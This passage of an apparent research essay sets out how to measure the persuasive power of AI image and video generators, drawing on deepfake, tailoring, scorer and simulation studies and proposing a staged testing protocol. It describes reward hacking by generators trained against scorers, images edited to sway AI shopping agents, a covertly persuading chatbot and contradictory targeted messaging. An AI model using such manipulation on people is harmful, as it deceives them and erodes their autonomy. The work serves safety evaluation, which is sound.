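The deepfake did more damage among the people it was not aimed at. Dobber and colleagues then looked at the most religious Christians who had voted for the party, and concluded that targeting can amplify a deepfake's effect in a small group. But only 14 people in that group saw the deepfake and 10 saw the real clip. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of 0.1. The reported p-value of 0.04 is one-sided; the usual two-sided value would be about 0.08. Opinions of the party also fell in this group, by 1.2 points out of 10, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

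The study had no second deepfake aimed at non-religious people, so it can't separate the effect of tailoring from a difference in how easily the two groups change their minds. It also shows that a question can measure the wrong thing. When asked why they found the video less than credible, many viewers talked about politicians in general, and only 12 of the 84 who doubted the deepfake said someone had probably manipulated it.

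A more personal method is to put viewers' own faces into the message. In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence*, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues (2008) blended photographs of American voters with photographs of candidates. Each voter saw a candidate blended with either their own face or another voter's. This is a clean version of the matched and mismatched design, because both pictures were blended in the same way. Voters preferred candidates blended with their own face, and they did not notice the manipulation. Before the 2004 presidential election, the blending influenced independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. It worked best with unfamiliar candidates, and party and policy mattered more than facial similarity.

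Those experiments used ordinary morphing of still photographs. A generator could now alter a speaking avatar in a similar way, but a campaign would still need a photograph of each voter.

### Whether cheap images make tailoring worthwhile

Simenec and colleagues cite a 2022 review whose title says that culturally adapting online health programmes "might not be worth the effort", and they argue that AI changes that. A graduate student with moderate video skills worked for two months on their four ads, with help from two undergraduates and two teenage advisers, who were paid $50 each.

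A small gain from tailoring can become worthwhile when production costs fall. Suppose tailoring adds 1 point per person in a community of 5,000, or 5,000 points in total. At the $15,000 per advertisement that Hewitt et al. assumed, each extra point costs $3. If a generated version costs $50, each extra point costs 1 cent. Tailored films could then be worth making for communities that were previously too small to justify the expense.

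But campaigns still have to learn what an audience values and find local people to check the result, and the Somali American ads depended on both. A campaign that skips these steps will mostly get superficial changes, and it can't easily find out whether they helped because detecting a 1-point gain takes thousands of participants.

The same cheap generator could instead make many versions of a video for a general audience, with only the best one shown. In the earlier example, keeping the best of ten videos added about 1.9 points, more than the 1 point from tailoring here. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) offers some indirect support for general appeals. When AI and human experts both matched their ads to people's personalities, viewers liked the AI and human ads about equally. When both used general techniques such as scarcity and appeals to authority, viewers preferred the AI ads 59% to 41%. Viewers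 did not compare the general ads with the matched ones, so this doesn't show that the general ads were better.

Campaigns can combine the two approaches by testing the same ten videos on each audience, then showing each audience the video that tested best with it. This doesn't require a theory of the audience's culture, but each test needs enough participants, which small communities may not have.

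Even if tailoring makes pictures only slightly more persuasive on average, it could also let a campaign send contradictory messages to different audiences. The levy campaign could show homeowners a picture suggesting that the levy will protect house prices, and tenants one suggesting that landlords will pay for it. Neither audience would see the other's picture, so few people would notice the contradiction. To detect this, an evaluator would have to ask each audience what the pictures imply and compare the answers.

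## Using AI models in place of human audiences

A campaign that makes a different picture for every audience has to test every picture. Testing 1,000 pictures on 150 people each would cost $375,000 at the $2.50 per person that Hewitt et al. assumed. An AI model can score the same pictures for a tiny fraction of that. Evaluators can prompt a model to rate how persuasive a picture is, train a model on people's past responses, or have a model answer a survey in the role of many different people. Evaluators can often use these methods to separate strong material from weak, but the methods are much worse at finding the best of several strong candidates.

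### Asking a model for a rating

The simplest method uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input. The evaluator gives it the picture of the flooded street and the message "Vote for the levy", asks it to rate from 0 to 10 how persuasively the picture supports the message, and repeats this for every picture. If the model instead chooses between two pictures, the evaluator should show it each pair in both orders, because its choice may depend on which picture comes first.

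*CAP* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2024) evaluates creativity, alignment and persuasiveness separately. To measure persuasiveness, it uses one model to describe the picture in words and a language model to give the picture seven scores from 0 to 5 based on that description. Another language model infers from the description the action the picture promotes and the reason for it, and software compares these with the intended message. The final persuasiveness score combines the seven scores with the result of this comparison.

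| Component | What the model scores | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Whether the picture suits the people the message is for | 0.21 |
| Benefit | Whether it turns features into benefits for the customer | 0.05 |
| Appeal | Whether it uses the right appeal (credibility, logic or emotion) | 0.25 |
| Elaboration | How detailed it is | −0.15 |
| Originality | How unusual it is | 0.24 |
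| Imagination | Whether it helps people imagine something new to them | 0.06 |
| Synthesis | Whether it connects things that are usually unrelated | −0.03 |
| Combined | | 0.78 |

*Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Two people judged each of 60 pairs of generated ads.*

Aghazadeh and Kovashka report that CAP's agreement with people is 0.53 higher than that of a language model that gives a single persuasiveness score. They suggest that combining the components lets their errors cancel out, but the way the image pairs were made may be a simpler explanation. In each pair, one image came from a bare message and the other from a detailed description that a language model had written. People thought the second image conveyed the message better in 92% of comparisons. If they judged persuasiveness the same way, a rule that always chose the second image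 would have an agreement of about 0.84. CAP may therefore be good at telling detailed ads from bare ones without being able to rank two detailed ads. For real ads, its agreement with people was only 0.34, but that test had just six pairs, and people hardly agreed with each other (0.31).

Aghazadeh and Kovashka also treat the fact that human-made ads get the highest scores as evidence that their metrics work. This assumes that human-made ads are more persuasive, which an evaluator can't assume when testing whether generated ads have overtaken them.

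Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, tested models on cases that should have been easy. From PVP, the Korean dataset of motivational images, they kept 562 image-message pairs that all four raters had scored 8 to 10 or all four had scored 0 to 2. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 99% of the persuasive images but called 44% of the unpersuasive ones persuasive. Its overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 68% for always answering "unpersuasive". Three smaller models were right 55 to 64% of the time.

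Overall accuracy understates how well GPT-5 did, because about two-thirds of the images were unpersuasive. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of image equal weight, was 77%. If a model simply rates too many images as persuasive, an evaluator can ask for graded scores and set a higher threshold. A model that rates the wrong images as persuasive is harder to correct. The odds that GPT-5 would overrate an unpersuasive image were 2.2 times as high if the image contained an object mentioned in the message. In an example from *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model rated a picture as persuasive for "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine, but people found the picture unpersuasive. In both studies, asking models to reason before answering did not reliably help.

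### Training a scorer on people's responses

An evaluator can also train a model on pictures that people have already judged, and hold some back to test how well it predicts judgements of new ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues did this with AI-generated images from PVP on which most raters agreed, and tested the models on messages that were not in the training data. Training on about 820 examples raised the balanced accuracy of four small models from 51–65% to 72–76%.

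The ratings in PVP measure perceived persuasiveness, which can differ from actual change, and a scorer trained on them has the same limitation. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.7 with people's ratings of different pictures, and those ratings correlate at 0.4 with the pictures' measured effects. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to the effects, its predictions correlate with the effects at only about 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4). Training on more ratings can improve the first correlation but not the second.

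Training a model on what people do avoids relying on their opinions of a message. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used randomised headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Models had to predict which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training on clicks | 53.7% |
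| Claude Opus 5.5, without training on clicks | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on clicks | 86.5% |

*Results for 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.*

A small model trained on the right data did much better than one of the strongest models of 2026, which lacked that training. Without that training, the small model preferred headlines with question marks, which readers were less likely to click.

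Jung and An also predicted how many likes short videos would get per view. A model trained on past likes and given descriptions of the videos' frames was right 79% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet without that training. But a simple rule based on video length was right 69% of the time, so evaluators should check that an AI scorer beats such rules before paying for it.

Clicks and likes don't measure persuasion either. Ideally, a scorer would learn from effects measured in randomised persuasion experiments. That would require testing many pictures on many people each, an expense the scorer is meant to avoid. The 617 campaign videos that Hewitt et al. analysed are the right kind of data, but there are fewer of them than the PVP images that Lee, Kim and colleagues used, and none came from a generator.

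### Simulated respondents

To simulate a survey, an evaluator writes a profile for each imaginary resident, such as a 52-year-old tenant who lives by the river and distrusts the council. The evaluator gives each profile to a language model and tells it to answer as that person would. The evaluator also shows the model either the picture of the flooded street or a placebo picture, chosen at random, and asks it to rate its support for the levy from 0 to 100. The simulated persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

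With 100,000 simulated residents, the confidence interval on this effect would be very narrow, but it would only apply to the model's answers. If those answers overstate the picture's effect on people by 3 points, simulating more residents won't reveal the error.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulations, lists the checks that researchers have used. Some compare the average answers of simulated and real people, and others compare simulated and real treatment effects. An evaluator of persuasion needs the second kind, because a model may have learned from published polls that tenants tend to oppose levies but still be unable to predict how a picture would change their minds.

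Most of the evidence on simulated audiences concerns text. Jung and An cite two 2026 papers, one by Hut and Masoero and one by Benomar and colleagues, in which simulated users correctly predicted the direction of past A/B test results 70 to 80% of the time. They also cite a review by Graeber and Roth of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size. A safety evaluator needs to know the size of a persuasive effect. Its direction is easy to predict because most messages move people at least slightly the intended way, so a simulation that always predicted success would usually be right.

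*What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) found that richer descriptions of the simulated people could make predictions worse. It compared simulated responses with real data from one Google Ads campaign, for five demographic groups. The best simulation was off by 26% on average, and its absolute error was about half that of the best method without a language model. However, the researchers identified the best instructions using the same campaign they were trying to predict, so the error would probably be larger for a new campaign.

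### Images that sway AI agents

Sometimes an AI model is the real audience, as when people ask an AI agent to choose a hotel or a pair of shoes for them. Sellers then have a reason to design pictures that appeal to the agent. *Visual Persuasion: What Influences Decisions of Vision-Language Models?* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested nine models on pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An image editor made each picture more appealing while trying to keep the same product, place or person. For instance, it might change the lighting around a house to twilight or put a candidate in business clothes. One such edit raised the chance that a model would choose the picture by about 20 to 40 percentage points.

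Cherep and colleagues then improved the edits over many rounds using feedback from an AI judge. They compared three optimisation methods and showed pictures to 154 people. Like the models, people generally preferred the edited pictures, choosing the originals about 30% of the time and the final versions 62 to 68% of the time. Models and people also chose pictures from the same method most often, but only the models clearly preferred some methods to others.

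| Optimisation method | Chosen by AI models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between two versions | 70% | 52% |
| New proposals against the current best | 60% | 48% |
| Revision from written criticism | 19% | 51% |

*Share of direct comparisons between final pictures that each method won. The figures for AI models are simple averages over the nine models.*

The human sample was too small to detect slight preferences, but it would probably have detected a gap as large as the one between 70% and 19%. An evaluator who used the models to predict people's choices would have confidently rejected the third method, although people liked its pictures about as much as those from the other methods.

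The choices also do not show that the pictures misled anyone. Some edits added better furniture to a hotel room, which is a good reason to choose the room if the furniture is real. Evaluators should report effects on agents separately from effects on people. They can find out whether a picture sways a shopping agent by testing the agent, without a human panel.

### What happens when a generator optimises for a score

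A scorer with a modest correlation can still help choose between pictures, but the gain is smaller than one would expect from the scores. If the true effects of 1,000 pictures have a standard deviation of 2 points, a perfect scorer would pick one about 6.5 points more persuasive than average. A scorer whose correlation with the true effects is 0.3 would pick one only about 1.9 points more persuasive than average.

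Even that assumes the correlation holds among the highest scores, which it may not, because those include the pictures the scorer overrates most. Training a generator to earn high scores makes this worse, since the generator learns to produce whatever the scorer overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several scorers, including HPS, which predicts which images people will prefer. As the generator's HPS scores rose, its images became garish and unrealistic. With every scorer they tried, it produced faults such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. Hong and colleagues then tested HPS on 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such faults and one that did not. HPS scored the better image higher in only 53% of pairs.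 Training against two scorers at once reduced the problem but did not solve it.

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator began adding unrequested people to scenes because the scorer used to train it gave higher scores to pictures of people. Scores from a second scorer, not used in training, also rose at first, then levelled off or fell as training continued.

These scorers measure how attractive or accurate an image is, not how persuasive it is. But *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how companies already train ad generators using models that predict clicks. Park and Kim's results suggest that a generator trained to get high persuasion scores from GPT-5 might fill the flooded street with sandbags and signs about the levy, because GPT-5 scores images too highly when they show objects that the message mentions.

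An evaluator who reports only an AI model's scores could exaggerate how persuasive a generator is. Testing only the top-scoring pictures on people could understate it, because that model may have given low scores to the most persuasive ones.

### Screening by machine, testing on people

A scorer can still help decide which pictures to test. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with advertising text. A scorer trained on past A/B tests guided a language model as it rewrote human-written ads. Meta then tested 40 of the AI versions and 10 human-written ads on real users, gradually showing the more successful ads to more people. The best AI version got 45% more engagement than the best human-written ad.

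The ad the scorer rated highest finished 43rd out of 50, so Meta would have done badly if it had used the scorer to pick the winner. Lee, Samson and colleagues stress that the scorer's top 30 included five of the six ads that beat the best human-made ad. But 30 ads chosen at random would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the scorer could rank the 50 finalists, though it had already helped to produce and select the 40 AI versions.

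*Creative4U* (2025) tested a model that selects images in month-long experiments on the shopping site Taobao. The images the model selected got 2.4% more clicks than those chosen by an existing method, or 1.3% more when Taobao's own ranking system made the final choice. Gains this small can be valuable to a large shopping site, but they don't justify doing without human tests.

For the levy, an evaluator could generate 1,000 pictures, score them all with an AI model, and test 40 random pictures and the 20 highest-scoring ones on people. With 150 viewers per picture and 6,000 people who see a placebo, this takes 15,000 participants, while testing all 1,000 pictures would take 156,000. The evaluator can use the random pictures to estimate the generator's average effect and to look for persuasive pictures that the scoring model underrated. The top 20 show how much a campaign could gain by using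 the scoring model to choose pictures. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, and those effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top 20 should be about 2.4 points more persuasive than the average picture.

The evaluator should also report the correlation between predicted and measured effects, using only the random pictures. Adding the 20 top scorers would usually make it look stronger, because extreme scores would be overrepresented. Noise in the human results has the opposite effect. The correlation the evaluator can expect to see is

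true correlation × √(τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the pictures' true effects, σ that of individual answers and n the number of viewers per picture. If τ is 2, σ is 25 and n is 150, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.35. With 40 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around 0.35 runs from 0.04 to 0.60. With 160 pictures it would run from 0.21 to 0.48, so an evaluator who plans to rely on the scorer for a long time should test more random pictures at the start.

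Predicted effects can correlate highly with measured effects and still be the wrong size. A simulation that predicts effects of 5, 10 and 15 points for pictures whose true effects are 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect correlation but exaggerates every effect fivefold. The evaluator should therefore also report the average predicted and measured effects. The evaluator should repeat all of these checks for each new generator, because its pictures may look nothing like the scorer's training pictures.

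## From measured effects to a judgement of dangerous capability

A persuasion test measures the average effect of one viewing on participants. A developer deciding whether to release a generator needs to know how many people a user could influence with it, how long the influence would last, and whether the user could have done the same without it. Estimating these from the test result requires several assumptions, some of which affect the answer more than the measured effect does.

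### From one viewing to a number of people

Suppose the government proposes a national version of the flood levy, and a million people watch a generated video about it. The video raises the share of viewers who support the levy by 0.5 percentage points more than the best realistic alternative would have. That is a net gain of 5,000 supporters. If a third of the effect lasts until the vote, about 1,700 remain.

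For a vote a few weeks away, a reasonable guess is that a third of the effect will remain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The effects of human-made videos have lasted about as well. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented students should get help with college costs. It raised support by 0.35 on a five-point scale, and by 0.20 five weeks later. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested television clips about breaking up technology companies. After a week, the clips kept 37 to 47% of their effect on the number of companies people wanted to break up, though the lower figure was not statistically significant.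 For a vote many months away, a third is probably too high, since the chatbots that competed with expert persuaders kept only about 14% of their effect after 5 to 10 months.

The calculation also assumes that the video works as well in ordinary life as in a survey, where people have to watch. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's survey effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. At 14%, the 1,700 supporters would fall to about 230.

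The table starts from those 230 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Lasting supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 100,000 | 10 million | 23 to 2,300 |
| Share of survey effect that survives outside | 1% | 60% | 17 to 1,000 |
| Uplift in the survey | 0.25 points | 1 point | 120 to 470 |
| Share that lasts | 14% | 57% | 98 to 400 |

*The middle values are 1 million viewers, 14%, 0.5 points and one third. The ranges for viewers and uplift are illustrative.*

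The total persuasive effect of an image or video depends mostly on how many people see it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this is generally true, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. A developer can't measure reach before release, so it has to give results for several possible audience sizes.

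The second source of uncertainty is the gap between surveys and ordinary life, and the figures for it are only the opinions of 12 people. A field experiment with a harmless video would therefore improve the estimate more than a larger survey. Evaluators also have to avoid counting inattention twice. The survey effect needs a large discount if "viewers" means everyone whose feed contained the video, but a smaller one if it means people who watched to the end.

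### Cost and competing messages

Practitioners told Chen, Kalla and colleagues that showing a video advertisement 1,000 times cost about $50 in the 2024 US election, so a million views would cost $50,000. If an agency's film costs $15,000 and a generated one costs $50, using the generator cuts the total bill by 23%, from $65,000 to about $50,000. For an audience of 5,000 people, it cuts the bill from $15,250 to $300. Cheap generation therefore helps most when the audience is small or people share the video for free.

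Opponents of the levy can use a generator too. If their video reaches 600,000 of the same people and works equally well in the other direction, the immediate gain of 5,000 supporters falls to 2,000. With equal reach, it would be zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides depend on the same AI models, the companies that build them could favour one side by choosing which positions the models will argue for.

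Corrections can also reduce a message's effect. In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots strengthened Americans' belief in conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. Outside an experiment, though, a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original. If it reaches a fifth of the viewers and fully reverses the effect on them, four-fifths of the total effect remains.

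### Whether repeated exposure adds up

Each repeated viewing may add less than the one before, so multiplying the effect of one viewing by the number of viewings can overstate the total. If one viewing has an effect of 0.5 points, multiplying gives 5 points for ten viewings. But if each later viewing adds half as much as the one before, the total will never exceed 1 point, however many viewings there are.

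An experiment with chatbots shows how misleading simple multiplication could be. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

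Repetition was not the only difference between the covert and open messages. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, and its arguments were probably shorter and easier to ignore, so we can't infer from the experiment what effect eight open conversations would have. The experiment also tested a chatbot rather than images. An unrequested picture in a news feed may have more in common with the covert remarks than with the open conversation, but that resemblance can't replace a measurement of the picture's effect.

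Baum and colleagues tested repetition more directly, with news articles about legalising marijuana. They found no reliable evidence that reading an article in each of two weeks had more effect than reading one only in the second week. But their estimates were very imprecise, because no combination of articles had more than 148 readers. They calculated that a good test of whether effects accumulate would need an unrealistic number of people.

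Repeating a message can make it less persuasive. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably became more likely to support action, while those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action. By default, evaluators should count the effect of one viewing once and present any larger figure as a separate scenario.

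### Three bases for a threshold

A developer could set its threshold for danger by the absolute effect, by uplift over skilled humans, or by cost. Suppose a generated video and an agency's film each raise support by 2 points, but the video costs a tiny fraction as much. The generator would fall below an absolute threshold of 3 points and below any threshold based on uplift, but it would count as dangerous under a threshold based on cost.

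Absolute effect is the measure closest to what people worry about, since a video that changes nobody's mind is harmless however cheap it is to make. But the effect depends heavily on the topic, and measuring it does not separate what AI adds from what any message would do. The teacher's video raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, as did a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a 10-point threshold, both would have counted as dangerous.

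Measuring uplift over skilled humans shows what AI adds to what they can already do, but the result can change within a year. In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. By March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le had tested seven newer models on a total of 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than the advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Sora 2 did worse than professional agencies in the Ipsos test, but that is not very reassuring if the person using it could never have hired an agency.

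Comparing cost at equal effect covers that case, but the estimates can vary widely with the assumptions behind them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. To be conservative, they assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of it. If advertisements instead kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

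It seems best to set a minimum absolute effect, below which a generator needs no further attention, and then to look at uplift and cost for the kind of user who causes concern. Google DeepMind's critical capability level for manipulation could be extended to images in this way. The developer should compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate. If the estimated uplift is 1 point and the interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3, the result is not statistically significant but does not rule out an uplift of 2 points.

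Setting the threshold is partly a choice between two mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Losing 1,700 supporters would change the result of a close local vote but not of a national one decided by 100,000 votes.

### Volume and limited attention

A generator that only matches human work could still matter because of volume. For the price of one $15,000 film, a propagandist could make 300 generated videos at $50 each and post them from many accounts.

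The usual reply is that attention is the scarce resource. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult. Making three hundred videos doesn't give residents more time to watch them. If residents see ten posts about the levy each week regardless, the propagandist can only take a larger share of those ten. Going from two posts to six would triple exposure rather than multiply it by 300.

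This reply is stronger for chatbots than for pictures. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a conversation with a chatbot on Meta and offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. A picture in an advertisement can persuade people who see it without their agreeing to a conversation. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That argument also applies less to pictures, which people often see without choosing to.

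Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that there is no real-world evidence of AI persuasion to match the experimental results. This is a good reason to doubt very large effects but a much weaker reason to doubt small ones, because a shift of half a point could not be distinguished from all the other influences on an election unless someone had randomised who saw the videos.

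### What ethics permits

Because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm, they use harmless topics, small stakes and invented targets. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them looking up the invented non-profits. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had been false, then had to take a quiz to check that they had understood.

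Consent is harder, because warning people may change the result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues tested. In *Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief did not detectably weaken the effect. The estimated loss was 1.8 points but could have been as large as 6, so the two studies may not disagree. A workable compromise is to tell everyone, including the control group, that some of the material may be misleading or try to influence them, and to explain the details afterwards. This keeps the comparison fair, though it may make all the effects somewhat smaller.

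Debriefing doesn't always work. Corrections reversed the effect of the conspiracy chatbots, but fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes did not restore viewers' opinions of the politicians. Researchers should therefore measure attitudes again after the debriefing and compare the exposed group with the control group. The study should be large enough to show that any remaining difference is small, because a small study would find no significant difference even if the damage remained. With the standard deviation of 25 points used earlier and a correlation of 0.8 with attitudes before the video, it needs about 960 people per group for a good chance of showing that any remaining difference is below 2 points. If the first participants do not return to baseline, researchers should improve the debriefing before showing the video to anyone else.

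### What harmless tests say about severe harm

These precautions limit what a test can show. Invented targets probably exaggerate persuasion, as the stranger in the deepfake experiments may have done. Small stakes may exaggerate it too, since someone who gives up a $1 bonus after watching a video might not give up $10,000. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about petitions and small donations, which they call relatively low-cost behaviours. Researchers could randomise the stakes, for instance between £1, £5 and £20. If the effect shrank steadily as the stakes rose, that would be a reason not to extrapolate from small sums to people's savings.

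These tests could also miss a danger because ethics committees may exclude the people most at risk, whom a real manipulator would seek out. Severe reactions may be too rare for a survey to find. If none of 3,000 viewers reacts dangerously, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, so a million viewers could include 1,000 who do, even if the average effect is near zero.

A low score in a harmless test can therefore support a claim such as "this generator is no better than existing films at changing opinions about local policy", but not the claim that the generator is unable to cause severe harm. A high score doesn't prove that the generator can cause such harm, but it is a good reason to add safeguards without waiting for proof.

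### A staged protocol

The protocol below combines methods from the studies described so far. It is not an established standard, and its sample sizes rely on the same assumptions as the earlier examples.

| Stage | Sample | Comparison | Outcomes | Follow-up | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretation | 300 people, who each describe four videos | Placebo videos | What viewers think the videos suggest | None | All prompts, refusals and rejected videos |
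| 2. Average effect | 6,000 people per group; 40 generated and 40 human-made videos | Placebo and human-made videos | One attitude chosen in advance; a small donation | Attitudes after debriefing | Absolute effect and uplift, with confidence intervals |
| 3. Best video | 2,000 new people per group | Placebo and the best human-made video | Same as stage 2 | One week and one month | Retest results only; share of the effect that lasts; drop-out |
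| 4. Repetition | 3,600 people per group, in a mock feed with opposing posts | Placebo, one viewing or five in a fortnight | Attitude, attention and belief that the video is real | One month | Effect on everyone assigned, including those who scrolled past |
| 5. Ordinary surroundings | 3,800 website visitors per group | No video and a human-made video | Sign-ups for a harmless service, such as flood warnings | Whether people are still signed up after a month | Sign-ups per person assigned; field effect as a share of survey effect |

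Only the first two stages should include false videos, because participants in those stages can learn the truth before they leave. The later stages last for weeks, so they should use accurate videos, which need no correction. The protocol therefore can't measure how long a false video's effect would last without a correction.

Stage 3 covers campaigns that keep the best of many videos. It needs extra participants because many may not return. In the experiments by Baum and colleagues on technology companies, only 38% and 54% of participants came back after a week. Stage 5 supplies the figure that the 12 experts could only guess at, if a survey panel also watches the same video and gets the same chance to sign up.

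The developer should publish its thresholds before stage 2 begins. It could reasonably stop after stage 3 if the upper ends of the confidence intervals for both the average video and the best video fall below its floor for absolute effect. Otherwise it should continue, then repeat the reach calculation with the measured values and publish the whole range of results. At the $2.50 per person that Hewitt et al. assumed, the first four stages would cost about $88,000 before follow-ups and bonuses.
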